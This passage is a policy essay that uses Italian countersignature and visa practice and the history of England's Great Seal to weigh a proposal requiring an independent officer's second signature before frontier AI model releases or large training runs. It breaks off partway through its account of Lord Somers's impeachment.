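# Countersignature as a check on AI releases: what Italy's Keeper of the Seals shows about requiring a second signature

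## What does Italy's Minister of Justice sign, and what would the equivalent be for AI?

A countersignature is a second person's signature that an act needs, in addition to the first, to be valid. France wrote this rule into its Constitution of 1791, and some form of it survives in many parliamentary states whose king or president stays out of day-to-day politics. In Italy, no act of the President of the Republic is valid without a minister's countersignature. The Minister of Justice, who keeps the old title of Guardasigilli (Keeper of the Seals), then adds a visa (*visto*) and the seal of the state to laws and the more important decrees before they are printed. A visa certifies that an officer has examined a document. Some kinds of visa have more legal force than others, and the Guardasigilli's is a weak one.

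A countersignature rule for AI would require an outside officer to sign after a company decides to release a powerful model and before the release goes ahead. Italy is a useful place to start because a single Italian law carries several signatures, each with a different legal force.

Under Article 89 of Italy's Constitution, the ministers who proposed an act of the President countersign it, joined by the Prime Minister when the act has the force of law or when a statute requires it. The Minister of Justice countersigns only as one of the proposers, and the visa is a separate task. People often mistakenly believe that the minister countersigns everything the President signs, perhaps because the minister's name appears at the foot of every law in the official gazette.

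### From the vote to the gazette

The Chamber of Deputies and the Senate must first approve the same text. The law is then complete as an act of Parliament but does not yet bind anyone. Carboni and Caporale (2022), in *Le Costituzioni della Repubblica*, treat the steps that follow as a separate phase, which gives the law its effect.

That phase opens with promulgation, which Articles 73 and 87 assign to the President, normally within a month of the vote. The President certifies that both chambers approved the same text, sets it out in full and orders everyone to observe it. Under Article 74, the President may instead return the law to Parliament once, with a message giving reasons, but must promulgate it if the chambers approve it again. Most Italian scholars see promulgation as a real control over the law's constitutionality and, to some degree, its merit. The jurist Livio Paladin, more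 cautiously, regarded it as merely the occasion on which the President exercises control.

The ministers' countersignatures go under the President's name. The signed original then goes to the Guardasigilli for the visa and the seal, and then to the *Gazzetta Ufficiale*, the official gazette. The law enters into force on the fifteenth day after publication unless it sets another date. Article 73 of the Constitution requires publication immediately after promulgation, but Presidential Decree 1092 of 1985 allows up to thirty days. The constitutional lawyers Mazzarolli and Girotto consider this a clear conflict.

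The effect of a missing signature depends on the stage. Without the countersignature, the President's act is invalid. The Constitutional Court held in 1959 that a law is already valid before publication and needs publication only to take effect. The visa comes between countersignature and publication. If a Guardasigilli withheld it, the law would exist but would bind nobody until the gazette printed it.

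### What the Guardasigilli may examine

The visa and the seal are older than the Italian state. A Kingdom of Sardinia law of 23 June 1854 required each original to carry the king's signature, the countersignature of the proposing minister, the visa of the Guardasigilli and the state seal. A royal decree of 1931 kept this arrangement. The legal basis today is Decree 1092/1985, which consolidated the rules on promulgation and publication after a 1984 reform.

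As Carboni and Caporale describe it, the minister may check only the outward form of the act: whether the promulgation formula is correct, whether the promulgated text matches the one Parliament approved, and whether there are copying errors. The seal then guarantees that the document is authentic. At this stage the minister may not consider whether the law is wise, or even constitutional. That makes the visa close to a ministerial duty (*atto dovuto*), an official task that leaves no discretion once the conditions are met.

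Parliament once considered giving the Guardasigilli more power to hold up laws and decrees. Article 6 of the Senato della Repubblica's *Norme sulla promulgazione e pubblicazione delle leggi e dei decreti* (1948), a bill that had already passed the Chamber, would have required the minister to suspend both visa and seal if there was a difficulty with the form of a law or decree, or if the minister thought a decree's content contrary to law. The minister would then have had to report at once to the Council of Ministers, the Italian cabinet. A committee of the Chamber had limited the check to form because it feared "serious and unacceptable" consequences, above all for urgent decrees, but the full Chamber restored the wider version. In the Senato della Repubblica's *Relazione della 2a Commissione permanente* (1948), the Senate's justice committee sided with the full Chamber. It acknowledged that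 the check would touch on merit as well as legality and expected good results if ministers used it wisely.

The bill seems never to have become law. In *Relazione della 2a Commissione permanente*, a report to the Senate on a later reform, Calarco (1982) still treated the royal decree of 1931 as the governing text. The later bill had the Guardasigilli apply the visa and seal, with no mention of suspending either. Even the 1948 version would have been a modest check, because the objection went to the cabinet, where the minister who had proposed the decree also sat.

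A limited search of parliamentary papers and legal commentary found no case of a Guardasigilli refusing the visa. This is only weak evidence that none ever has, though a minister who checks only for formulas and copying errors has few occasions to refuse.

Italy went on making laws without its seal during the Second World War. After the armistice of September 1943, the government moved to Brindisi, in the far south. A decree of 30 October suspended the sealing of laws until conditions improved and let the head of government give the visa in place of the Guardasigilli.

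The other episode concerns the Constitution. On 27 December 1947 the provisional head of state, Enrico De Nicola, signed three copies, the presidents of the Assembly and of the Council of Ministers countersigned, and the Guardasigilli, Giuseppe Grassi, added his visa. The gazette printed the text the same day, with mistakes. In Article 107 the printers changed "functions" to "functionaries", and the gazette published a correction a week later. The published wording of Articles 13 and 39 still differs from the signed original, and Carboni and Caporale attribute the Article 13 difference to a misprint. Grassi had put his visa on the originals, which went into the archives, but the public read the text printed in the gazette.

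### The signatures under Italy's AI law

Law 132 of 2025 is Italy's general law on artificial intelligence. Among other things, it makes the country's digital administration and cybersecurity agencies the national AI authorities and makes it a crime to spread harmful deepfakes. The Senate approved it in March 2025, the Chamber amended it in June, and the Senate gave final approval on 17 September. President Sergio Mattarella promulgated it on 23 September, and it appeared in the gazette on 25 September. The table covers the law's closing lines in order, as the Gazzetta Ufficiale (2025) printed them.

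| Line in the gazette | What it does | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Formula beginning "La presente legge, munita del sigillo dello Stato" | Refers to the state seal, orders the law into the official collection and commands everyone to observe it | Promulgation formula |
| "Data a Roma, addì 23 settembre 2025" | Gives the place and date of promulgation | Promulgation |
| "Mattarella" | The President promulgates | Articles 73 and 87 |
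| "Meloni, Presidente del Consiglio dei ministri" | Giorgia Meloni countersigns as Prime Minister; she was also a proposer | Article 89 |
| "Nordio, Ministro della giustizia" | Carlo Nordio countersigns as a proposing minister | Article 89 |
| "Visto, il Guardasigilli: Nordio" | Nordio gives the visa | Decree 1092/1985 |

Nordio's name appears twice, for unrelated reasons. He countersigned because he and Meloni presented the bill, a fact recorded on the title page of the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025). If another minister had presented it with Meloni, that minister would have countersigned, and Nordio's name would appear only on the last line. This happened with an economic law of 6 August 2008, which Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi and five ministers countersigned. Angelino Alfano, then Minister of Justice, was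 not among them, and his name appears only beside the visa.

So the person who checked the form of the AI law was also one of its authors. This does little harm when the task is to compare two texts, but it would matter a good deal if anyone relied on the visa to catch a bad law. The same overlap can recur under Article 24 of the law, which lets the government issue further decrees on unlawful uses of AI, proposed by the Prime Minister and the Minister of Justice.

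### Whose decision does a countersignature record?

The countersignature began as a way of assigning blame. Under the *Statuto albertino*, the constitution of the Italian monarchy, the king's person was "sacred and inviolable" and nobody could hold him accountable. Article 67 made ministers responsible in his place, and no law or act of government had force without a minister's signature. The French writer Chateaubriand had argued in 1816 that any error was the minister's and not the king's.

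The king still held real power. Mastropaolo, in *Articolo 89*, a commentary on that article of the republican constitution, rejects for Italy the maxim that the king reigns but does not govern. The acts Italian kings signed expressed their own will, and the minister's will was secondary. But ministers had to defend those acts before Parliament, which gave them good reason to want a say in them, and over the decades the power to set policy moved towards ministers.

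The assembly that wrote the republican Constitution kept the countersignature for an elected President. Its members disagreed about how strong he should be. Vittorio Emanuele Orlando, the leading jurist of the older generation, wanted a head of state with real influence over government, while Meuccio Ruini, who chaired the drafting commission, wanted a regulator who did not govern. Both wanted a minister to countersign the President's acts. Others doubted that this would restrain anyone, and one deputy, La Rocca, compared the President to the cat in Krylov's fable, which listens politely to the cook's sermon and goes on eating.

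Late in the drafting, the assembly changed "competent minister" to "proposing minister", a phrase that came from the law of 1854 by way of the royal decree of 1931. Many scholars called this an oversight, because the older rule had covered only some of the king's acts. The prevailing view today is that the minister responsible for the subject should countersign, regardless of the literal wording. The doubt lasted for decades. In the reform bill that Calarco presented in 1982, the government had written "competent" and the committee changed it back to "proposing".

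Scholars disagree about whose decision an act signed by the President contains, and they have given three main answers. Costantino Mortati held that such acts are governmental, meaning that the ministers decide and the President only checks their decision. Carlo Esposito saw the countersignature as evidence of personal collaboration, which makes the act look more like a joint one. Later scholars, now in the majority, sorted the acts by type instead of seeking a single answer. Some acts are governmental, some are joint, and others are presidential, such as choosing five judges of the Constitutional Court or returning a law to Parliament. For a few, signing is obligatory.

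The classification matters when the two signatories disagree. If an act is governmental, the countersigning minister is its author, so the President has nothing to sign without the minister. If it is joint, each can block the other. If it is presidential, the minister must countersign, which is how the Constitutional Court treated pardons in 2006. Mastropaolo thinks it is a mistake to oblige the minister to sign, because a minister with no choice cannot reasonably be held accountable to Parliament for the content, and then nobody is accountable for the President's use of the power. He thinks the minister's will should tend to prevail in a disagreement, because the President is not the head of the executive.

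A practical argument against Mastropaolo's reading is that if ministers could refuse to countersign the message by which a President returns a law, a government could block the one control the President has over its bills. The reading fits the ordinary decree well but this case badly, which is probably why acts are still sorted by type.

The ordinary decree is a misleading model for AI releases because its second signature belongs to the minister who drafted it. The President, whose name comes first on the page, can object by asking for changes or even refusing to sign. In an AI version, the developer would correspond to the minister. The outside officer would be closer to the President deciding whether to promulgate a law, or to the Guardasigilli, who holds the visa, and those two have very different powers.

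### The AI version and four tests

Under the proposal for AI, a developer could not lawfully release the weights of a frontier model or begin a large training run until an officer independent of the developer had also signed. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. The developer would decide and sign first. The officer would be the second signatory, meaning the person whose signature the law requires in addition to the decision-maker's.

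Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A training run is the computation that produces the weights. Engineers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. In an open release, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone can copy, run and alter them, and nobody can recall the copies. In a hosted release, users reach a model that runs on computers the developer or its partners control, and the developer can still withdraw it. Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the developer's own organisation, can begin before any release, so a signature required only at release would come too late for that use.

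Four tests separate a signature that controls something from one that only records it.

1. May the officer refuse? An officer with a ministerial duty has to sign once the papers are in order. At the visa the Guardasigilli may object to a wrong formula or a miscopied clause, and that is about all. An AI officer confined to confirming that the developer had filed every form would be in the same position, however dangerous the model.

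2. Does the refusal bind? A binding refusal stops the act unless a stated procedure overrides it. The President's return of a law under Article 74 passes, since the law stops until both chambers vote again. The 1948 bill was less clear. The Guardasigilli would have suspended the visa and reported to the cabinet, but the article had no rule for what came next.

3. Does the officer see the evidence independently? For the visa this is easy, because the minister compares the text that Parliament approved with the text that the President promulgated, and neither depends on the word of the minister who proposed the law. An AI officer would have to judge what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Most of that evidence starts out with the developer, who also chooses which experiments to run.

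4. Can the act take effect without the signature? An Italian law normally cannot, because courts and officials apply what the gazette has published and the visa comes before the gazette. Even so, the government of 1943 dispensed with the seal by decree when it became inconvenient. With model weights the difficulty is physical. A file of weights runs equally well whether or not an officer has signed for it, so the signature would need something else behind it, such as penalties for the developer or control over the files and the computers.

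## Has a second signature ever stopped an act of the Italian state?

Yes, though refusals have more often delayed an act or rerouted it than ended it. In 2004 a Minister of Justice refused to countersign a pardon and held it up for eighteen months. In 2009 a President refused to sign a decree-law, and the government took the same text to Parliament. A €13.5 billion bridge has been waiting since October 2025 for a visa from the Court of Auditors (Corte dei conti). The Court's visa is much stronger than the Guardasigilli's.

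### The pardon of Ovidio Bompressi

Ovidio Bompressi, who had a 22-year sentence for the 1972 murder of Luigi Calabresi, a police commissioner, in Milan, asked for a pardon. President Carlo Azeglio Ciampi read the file and on 8 November 2004 told the Minister of Justice, Roberto Castelli, that he had decided to grant it and asked him to prepare the decree. Castelli replied on 24 November that he could not agree, either on constitutional grounds or on the merits. Ciampi then brought a *conflitto di attribuzione*, the procedure by which one branch of the state asks the Constitutional Court to rule that another has interfered with its powers. The Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza n. 200 anno 2006* (2006), the resulting judgment, records both positions.

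Ciampi argued that Article 87 gives the power of pardon to the President alone and that neither the Constitution nor any statute requires a minister to propose a pardon first. If a minister could refuse to draft the decree, he would share in the decision and could block a pardon by doing nothing. Ciampi also argued that pardons exist to soften the criminal law where it offends a deeper sense of justice, and that this calls for an impartial figure outside the government. On this view, the minister gathers the facts and gives an opinion, then signs much as a notary certifies a document.

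Castelli argued more briefly that the Constitution makes the Minister of Justice responsible for proposing pardons. This fits the wording of Article 89, under which the "proposing" ministers countersign. He also worried in his note that a pardon for one prisoner might breach equality before the law. He did not appear before the Court, so the judges had only his note to weigh against the President's brief.

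The Court sided with Ciampi. A pardon sets aside a sentence passed by an independent judge, and earlier rulings had already taken ministers out of the enforcement of sentences. The Court concluded that someone outside party politics should decide on pardons and grant them only for exceptional humanitarian reasons. Pardons had been granted more freely in the past, when they were almost a tool of prison policy, and the state issued 1,003 acts of clemency in 1966. A 1986 reform expanded the other ways to soften a sentence, and the number fell to 104 in 1987 and later to a few dozen.

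The Court therefore classed pardons as presidential acts, like messages to Parliament and the appointment of life senators, and treated the minister's countersignature on them as a formality.

The Court annulled Castelli's note. A minister who disagrees with the President must still open and complete the investigation when the President asks, and may then object on legal grounds or on the merits. If the President is not persuaded, he issues the decree anyway and explains why in it. The minister's countersignature certifies only that the investigation was complete and the procedure regular, and the minister is politically responsible only for that part.

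By the time the Court filed its judgment on 18 May 2006, both men had left office. Ciampi's term had ended three days earlier, and a centre-left government had just replaced Silvio Berlusconi's. The new President, Giorgio Napolitano, pardoned Bompressi on 31 May with the agreement of the new minister, Clemente Mastella, so nobody had to enforce the ruling against the minister who had resisted.

Many scholars disliked the reasoning. *La Corte sul potere di grazia*, by the constitutional lawyer Rescigno, lists six rules in the judgment about who must investigate, propose and sign, none of which he found in the text of the Constitution. He then worked out six more that the Court's logic seemed to require. For example, if a pardon is lawful only for humanitarian reasons, a minister who thinks the motive is political could presumably still refuse to sign, and the dispute would go back to the Court.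 A minister might also ignore the ruling. On the Court's premises nobody else could sign instead, so the decree would stay invalid even if prosecutors charged the minister with neglect of duty.

Rescigno preferred to leave the matter to politics. In his view, the President and the government can each block the other, as the two chambers of Parliament can over a bill, and they have to bargain. He pointed out that the Prime Minister, Berlusconi, had let it be known that he favoured the pardon. Berlusconi could have countersigned in Castelli's place, at the risk of a government crisis.

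The reply is that if the President and the minister can block each other, the prisoner has no remedy and the President can use his power only when the minister allows it. The Court described this as an unacceptable veto. On the risk of paralysis, Rescigno argued that constitutions often let one body block another and that politicians usually resolve the deadlock. He also predicted that a new President and a new government would agree on the Bompressi pardon, as they soon did.

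Rescigno is probably right about the wording of the Constitution. The Court itself notes in its judgment that in October 1947 the Constituent Assembly rejected a proposal to exempt the President's "prerogative" acts from countersignature. The Court's case is stronger on the purpose of a pardon, since a government that controlled pardons could use them to undo the work of the courts.

Ferrari (2026), in *Dubbi sull’ammissibilità della revoca del provvedimento di grazia*, shares Mastropaolo's worry about accountability and wants every presidential decree to count as a joint act. Ferrari (2021), in *Tra poteri e responsabilità. Prerogative presidenziali e controfirma ministeriale*, praised Carlo Esposito's reading for the same reason, and took that reading to mean that the minister who countersigns is formally the act's only author.

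Since 2006, the minister has been allowed to object to a pardon but not to refuse to sign it. Castelli's refusal was not legally binding, but it still blocked the pardon for eighteen months, because a pardon cannot take effect without a signed decree and the ministry drafts the decree.

The ministry also holds the evidence. Judges and prosecutors send their opinions there, and until 2003 a minister could close an unpromising case without telling the President. Ciampi ended that practice a year before the dispute by asking to hear the outcome of every investigation. The President still depends on the ministry for facts. On 27 April 2026 the President's office published a letter asking the minister for further checks on the pardon of Nicole Minetti, a former regional politician, and the minister passed the request to the judicial authorities.

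Article 89 requires a signature but does not mention refusal, and the Court resolved the question by ruling that the minister must sign. An AI rule intended to give an officer a real choice would therefore have to spell out the power to refuse and the grounds for using it.

### The decree-law on Eluana Englaro

Eluana Englaro had been in a vegetative state since a car crash in 1992. In July 2008, after a long legal fight by her father, the Milan Court of Appeal authorised the withdrawal of her feeding tube. A clinic in Udine began to reduce her feeding on 6 February 2009. That day, Berlusconi's cabinet approved a decree-law that would have forbidden anyone to withhold food and water from patients who could not feed themselves.

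A decree-law is an emergency measure. Under Article 77 of the Constitution it has the force of law immediately, but it lapses unless Parliament converts it into an ordinary law within sixty days. Like other government decrees with the force of law, it needs the President's signature.

Napolitano had warned Berlusconi by letter that he would not sign the decree. Article 77 allows decree-laws only in extraordinary cases of necessity and urgency, and he saw nothing new in the situation except the publicity around the case. He also objected that the decree would override a final court ruling, and he cited earlier Presidents who had turned back decree-laws, including Sandro Pertini in 1980. The ministers approved the text anyway, and Napolitano refused to sign it.

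The government responded within hours by turning the decree into a bill, which Napolitano allowed to go to Parliament. Berlusconi also said he might ask voters to change the Constitution if a government could not rely on decree-laws. The Senate was debating the bill on the evening of 9 February when news came that Englaro had died, and the bill went no further. In 2017 Parliament passed an end-of-life care law that instead let patients refuse artificial feeding.

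In this case the President withheld the first signature, rather than a minister withholding the second. Scholars still disagree about whether he may refuse a decree-law outright or only ask the cabinet to reconsider. Article 74 settles that question for laws, but the Constitution has no matching rule for decree-laws. In practice the government treated the refusal as binding and did not try to publish the decree without his signature.

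Napolitano could judge the matter without the government's help because he had the text of the decree and the court rulings were public. The decree could not take effect without his signature, so the clinic had no new law to obey.

The government could still lawfully get around the refusal by having Parliament pass the same rule as an ordinary law. But that took more than three days, and the government turned out to have only three. A refusal that only delays an act can decide the outcome when events move faster than the procedure for overriding it.

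### How the Court of Auditors reviews an act

The Court of Auditors checks public accounts and tries officials for losses they cause to public funds. Article 100 of the Constitution also gives it a preventive review of the legality of government acts. A 1994 law lists the acts that need this review, including spending plans and resolutions of CIPESS, the committee of ministers that approves large public investments. An act on the list has no effect until the Court gives its visa and registers it, or the time limit runs out. Laws and decree-laws are outside the review, which gives a government some room to change the rules that the Court applies.

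The act goes first to a control office, which has thirty days to pass it or refer it to a panel of magistrates called the section. A request for explanations or documents stops the thirty-day count. If the act is referred, the section has another thirty days to decide. Since 2000 the whole review has also been limited to sixty days from the day the act arrives, plus at most thirty more while officials answer questions.

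If the Court does not decide within the time limit, the act takes effect. The Court can therefore block an act only by deciding to refuse it, not by being slow or short of staff.

Under rules that go back to 1934, the Council of Ministers may also resolve that an act must go ahead despite the Court's refusal. The Court's joint sections then reconsider the act and, if they still object, register it with reservation (*registrazione con riserva*) and report it to Parliament. The government cannot override a few kinds of refusal, such as one for spending beyond the budget. Registration with reservation puts an act into effect but does not make it lawful, so people harmed by the act can still challenge it in the administrative courts.

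### The bridge over the Strait of Messina

On 6 August 2025 CIPESS approved the design and financial plan for a suspension bridge between Sicily and Calabria. In September the Court of Auditors sent the government observations and requests for more documents, according to *Ponte Stretto, AD Ciucci* (2025), a statement by the bridge company, Stretto di Messina. The company's chief executive, Pietro Ciucci, stressed that this was not a rejection. One request, reported in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Ponte Stretto, what were the first findings of the Court of Auditors*, concerned safety costs and an increase of €206,521,286 recorded in 2011.

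The section refused the visa on 29 October. Ferrovie.it's *Stop al Ponte sullo Stretto* (2025) reported that about €13.5 billion in funding was at stake. In November the section also refused an amendment to the agreement between the transport ministry and the company. L'Indipendente's *Dalla Corte dei Conti una nuova bocciatura al Ponte sullo Stretto* (2025) treated this second refusal as a consequence of the first, because the amendment depended on the CIPESS resolution.

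The government reacted angrily. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni called the refusal one more judicial intrusion into the choices of government and Parliament (Brugarino, 2025, *Ponte sullo Stretto bocciato dalla Corte dei Conti*). Transport minister Matteo Salvini called it a political decision.

The reasons the Court published on 27 November were legal ones. Prima Pagina News (2025) listed breaches of European directives, gaps in the environmental review and a missing opinion from the transport regulator. The environmental objection rests on the EU's Habitats Directive, which lets a project damage a protected site only if there is no alternative and an overriding public interest requires it. The Court found that the government had not properly shown this. It also doubted that the state could revive an old construction contract, after large changes to its terms, without a new tender. The regulator's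 missing opinion concerned the tolls.

A government set on building at once could have used registration with reservation. Foà (2026), in *Lo schema di decreto-legge per il Ponte sullo Stretto*, set out the choice as either that route or new measures that met the Court's objections. Ciucci chose the latter. He told L'Indipendente (*Ponte sullo Stretto, la storia infinita*, 2025) that the company wanted full registration and would reopen the procedures to meet the Court's objections, though without a new tender. This was probably prudent, because overriding the Court would have left the alleged breaches of EU law open to challenge by the European Commission or a rival bidder.

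The next year went largely on repairs:

- In 2026 the missing regulator gave its view on the project, in the Autorità di regolazione dei trasporti's *Parere n. 39/2026* (2026).
- On 5 August the cabinet approved a new statement of overriding public interest, which Ciucci, in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ponte Stretto*, called a fundamental step towards a fresh CIPESS resolution.
- The national public works council then gave a unanimous favourable opinion. In October Ciucci told Calabrò (2026), in *Ponte sullo Stretto, Ciucci a StrettoWeb*, that the project now met all the Court's findings.

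Even so, on 23 November 2026 the project still needed both the new CIPESS resolution and the Court's visa, according to Zazoom's *Ponte sullo Stretto di Messina Salvini* (2026). Salvini called the following two weeks decisive.

The Court can refuse its visa, and its refusal has held for more than a year even though the cabinet could legally have overridden it. The Court can also ask for documents the government has not volunteered, although it relies on officials to produce them and does not run its own surveys of the seabed. Without the visa, the resolution could not take effect, so the money it assigned could not be released.

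The refusal is also not necessarily final. If the government has fixed the defects, the Court should register the new resolution, whatever its magistrates think of the bridge. Preventive review can force a government to follow the law when it pursues a bad project, but it cannot stop the project if it is lawful.

### The government's answer to the Court

While the company was correcting its file, the government considered narrowing the Court's review. Prima Pagina News' *Ponte sullo Stretto, bozza dl* (2026) reported that a draft decree-law in January 2026 would have limited the review to the CIPESS resolution on the bridge's financial plan, excluding the connected acts. Foà's subtitle described this as the controlled party limiting its controller's powers.

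The cabinet approved a decree-law in February. Salvini insisted, in L'Indipendente's *Il governo ci riprova* (2026), that no rule limiting the Court had ever existed, since it "would be illegal, illegitimate, impossible". The Court continued to review connected acts. A certificate from the Corte dei conti (2026) shows that a decree on the bridge's programme agreement arrived on 27 April and passed on 15 May, with an observation attached. This quick review, which took eighteen days, suggests that the magistrates were not simply obstructing the project.

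A wider reform had started before the dispute. The Chamber passed it in April 2025, and it became Law 1 of 7 January 2026. It caps what officials must repay when their gross negligence costs the public money, in most cases at 30% of the damage. It also widens a rule that protects officials from such claims once an act has passed preventive review, so they now have more reason to want the visa. The government has more say over the Court, which gives the visa, because the law authorises it to reorganise the Court by decree.

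The Court's independence also came under strain in another way. In June 2026 Rome prosecutors were investigating alleged attempts to steer its decision on the bridge, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Dal decreto alla bocciatura della Corte dei conti*. The association of the Court's magistrates expressed confidence in the prosecutors, and warned in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ponte Stretto* that the reforms under way could compromise the Court's impartiality. If the allegations are true, some people thought the Court's visa important enough to risk trying to influence it, whereas there is little reason to lobby the Guardasigilli over copying errors.

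### Why one visa stops projects and the other does not

The Guardasigilli and the Court of Auditors both write *visto* on an act of state before it takes effect. They differ mainly in what each may check. The Guardasigilli compares the text with the one Parliament approved. The Court checks an act against all the law that applies to it, including EU directives, so it has many possible grounds for refusing a large project. Legislators had written those grounds down beforehand, so the Court did not have to decide whether the bridge was a good idea, and it could answer Meloni's charge of intrusion by pointing to specific rules.

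The signatory's job security also matters. The Guardasigilli sits in the cabinet and may have drafted the law in question, as Carlo Nordio had with the AI law. A minister who refused a visa would be opposing colleagues and could lose the post if the coalition wanted it back. The Court's members are career magistrates, and Article 100 requires the law to protect their independence from the government. That protection is limited, because the government appoints some of the members and can now redraw the Court's organisation, but magistrates do not lose their jobs for voting against a minister's project.

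The Court must also give written reasons. These gave the government a list of defects, which it spent much of 2026 correcting. They also exposed the Court to criticism, because lawyers could check each ground against the directives. Castelli gave reasons in 2004, but they were mostly about his right to refuse. The Guardasigilli gives no reasons with the visa.

An officer needs access to the file, but access alone gives no power. Castelli had the whole Bompressi file, since his own ministry had assembled it, and still lost because the Constitutional Court held that the decision was not his. The Court of Auditors had to ask for much of what it read about the bridge. Its questions mattered because the same magistrates could refuse the visa if the answers were poor.

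An AI officer modelled on the Court would need similar rules to apply, and legislators would have to write them before any developer asked for a signature. Environmental and procurement law took decades to reach the detail that the Court relied on in 2025. If the officer had only a general duty to keep the public safe, any refusal would have to rest on personal judgment, even with secure tenure and full access to the developer's tests. The developer could then accuse the officer of making policy, more plausibly than Meloni accused the Court.

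## What did keeping the seal apart from the signature achieve in England and the United States?

Keeping the seal apart from the signature helped to show that official documents were genuine, made it easier to trace who had handled them, and sometimes delayed the documents. It also gave Parliament an official to blame. It did not give the keeper of the seal a lasting veto. English chancellors objected to documents and then sealed them, or stood by while someone else did. In Illinois, an official's refusal to sign and seal a Senate appointment kept the new senator out of his seat for nine days in January 2009.

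Seal custody means that someone other than the signer keeps the instrument that authenticates a document. In the Italian disputes, an officer's power depended on a right to refuse. A keeper also physically holds something the signer needs, as the holder of a cryptographic key does today.

### From the royal signature to the Great Seal

The separation began as a convenience, because medieval English kings travelled while the Great Seal, which authenticated the most solemn acts of state, stayed with the Chancery, the chancellor's writing office. By the early thirteenth century kings carried a smaller privy seal for their own letters. In the fourteenth century the privy seal came into wider use in government, and the king's secretary took charge of a third seal, the signet.

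The seals came to form a chain. A statute of 1535 fixed the order, partly to protect the fees of the clerks along the way. A grant or pardon normally went through four stages:

1. The king signed the text, usually after a secretary of state and one of the Crown's law officers had dealt with it.
2. A clerk of the signet took the signed text as authority and issued a warrant under the signet to the Lord Privy Seal.
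3. The Lord Privy Seal's office relied on that warrant to issue another, under the privy seal, to the Lord Chancellor.
4. The Lord Chancellor relied on the privy seal warrant to have the final document, known as letters patent, written out and sealed with the Great Seal.

Each keeper could therefore show on whose authority he had acted, and the offices kept records of what passed through them. In a speech printed in Grey's Debates for 1679, Sir Francis Winnington, a former solicitor general, said the many stages also gave subjects a chance to object to a grant. They could enter a caveat, a formal notice asking an office not to pass the document, but they lost that chance if the document skipped the offices. Two days later, in a debate also reported there, Henry Powle argued that documents had to pass through hands "that may be accountable for them". He thought a grant sealed without a warrant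 was void, and he cited the jurist Edward Coke, who had called such sealing treason.

The UK Parliament's *Great Seal Act, 1884* ended the need for the privy seal and repealed the statute of 1535. Since then, one warrant signed by the monarch has been enough to authorise use of the Great Seal, provided that the Lord Chancellor, a secretary of state, the Lord High Treasurer or two Treasury commissioners countersign it. The Act also made one official, the Clerk of the Crown in Chancery, responsible for preparing the warrants. The parts of the Act still in force make it an offence to obtain the seal by an unauthorised route. Some routine documents can be sealed on the Lord Chancellor's authority alone.

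The Lord Chancellor is still the seal's official keeper and is now also the Secretary of State for Justice. The Crown Office, a unit of about four people in the Ministry of Justice, looks after the seal and applies it. Under the 1884 Act, the Lord Chancellor may countersign a warrant and then seal the document it authorises. The same minister can therefore carry out both checks, much as Carlo Nordio's name appears twice on Italy's AI law.

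### The Earl of Danby's pardon

Thomas Osborne, Earl of Danby, was Lord Treasurer and one of Charles II's chief ministers. In December 1678 the House of Commons impeached him, meaning it prosecuted him before the House of Lords. He had helped the king negotiate for French money, and the charges included treasonable dealings with foreign powers. Charles suspended Parliament and, before a new one met, gave Danby a full pardon. Kesselring (2021) explains in *A New Years Gift and the Power to Pardon* that this caused alarm because, if the king could pardon a minister whom Parliament had impeached, Parliament could hold neither the king nor his agents to account.

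On 22 March 1679 the Commons sent a committee round the offices to find out how the pardon had passed. Two days later, according to the journal of the House of Commons, the committee reported that neither secretary of state had known of the pardon and that the signet and privy seal offices had no entry for it. The Lord Privy Seal had first heard of it when the king mentioned it in Parliament. He said he would have considered it very carefully before passing it if it had come to him.

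The Lord Chancellor, Heneage Finch, then told the committee that Danby had brought him the pardon and asked for secrecy, saying he would use it only if false witnesses appeared against him. Finch said he twice advised Danby to send it through the regular offices, where it would become public, but Danby replied that the king was determined to keep it private.

Charles then ordered Finch to bring the Great Seal to Whitehall, where Finch laid it on a table. The king had it taken out of its bag, signed the parchment and told the man who usually carried the seal's purse to apply the seal. Finch told the committee that he had no power to prevent this, and that he did not consider the seal to be in his custody while the man was sealing the pardon.

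The first and last steps had thus taken place in one room, on one man's orders, and the steps between them had been skipped. Finch had good reason to play down his part, since Powle had already said that a chancellor who passed an irregular pardon deserved impeachment. But the committee had checked for itself that the entries were missing. Finch's reluctance is also believable because he was not Danby's enemy. According to History of Parliament's *FINCH, Heneage (1621-82)*, he owed his office largely to Danby's efforts and later voted against condemning Danby by statute.

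Several MPs thought Finch had failed in his duty. One, Vaughan, said that allowing the pardon was as bad as anything Danby had done. Serjeant Ellis, a lawyer, suggested that the chancellor should have told the king how improper the pardon was. Charles nevertheless made Finch an earl in 1681, and Finch kept his post until he died in 1682.

The irregular sealing let the Commons argue that the pardon was void, but Charles had already told Parliament that if the form was defective he would grant the pardon "ten times over". The stronger objection was to pardoning an impeached minister at all. In April a committee reported to the House of Commons that it had found no precedent, and in May the House voted the pardon illegal and void. Danby complained in a petition, preserved by Linguistic DNA, that his lawyers dared not defend the pardon after that vote.

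Danby spent about five years in the Tower of London but suffered no worse punishment. In 1701 the Act of Settlement provided that no royal pardon could block an impeachment, and Kesselring connects the affair with the similar limit in the US Constitution. Parliament could make a lasting rule, while Finch could only object, and a later chancellor might not have objected at all.

### Lord Somers and the blank commission

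In August 1698 John Somers, Lord Chancellor to William III, was at the spa town of Tunbridge Wells when he received a letter from the king, who was in Holland. William was negotiating with France over who would inherit the Spanish empire. He wanted a commission under the Great Seal giving his negotiators full powers, with blanks for their names, and he wanted it kept secret from the clerks who wrote it out.

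Somers consulted a few colleagues and wrote back that France might not be sincere, and that if it gained Sicily it would control trade with the eastern Mediterranean. But he left the decision to the king and sealed the blank commission. By his own account, he heard nothing more until late September, when he learned that the negotiators had signed a treaty. He later sealed its ratification, which also contained blanks.

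The Commons impeached Somers in 1701, after voting by 189 to 182 that he was guilty over the treaty. The articles of impeachment, in the journal of the House of Lords, accused him of sealing the commission without a lawful warrant and later trying to get one, as though he had had it in time. They also alleged that he had failed to enter the documents in the Chancery's records, and that the ratification had gone abroad with one entire sheet blank, which would mean the seal had certified a text that other people could still fill in.

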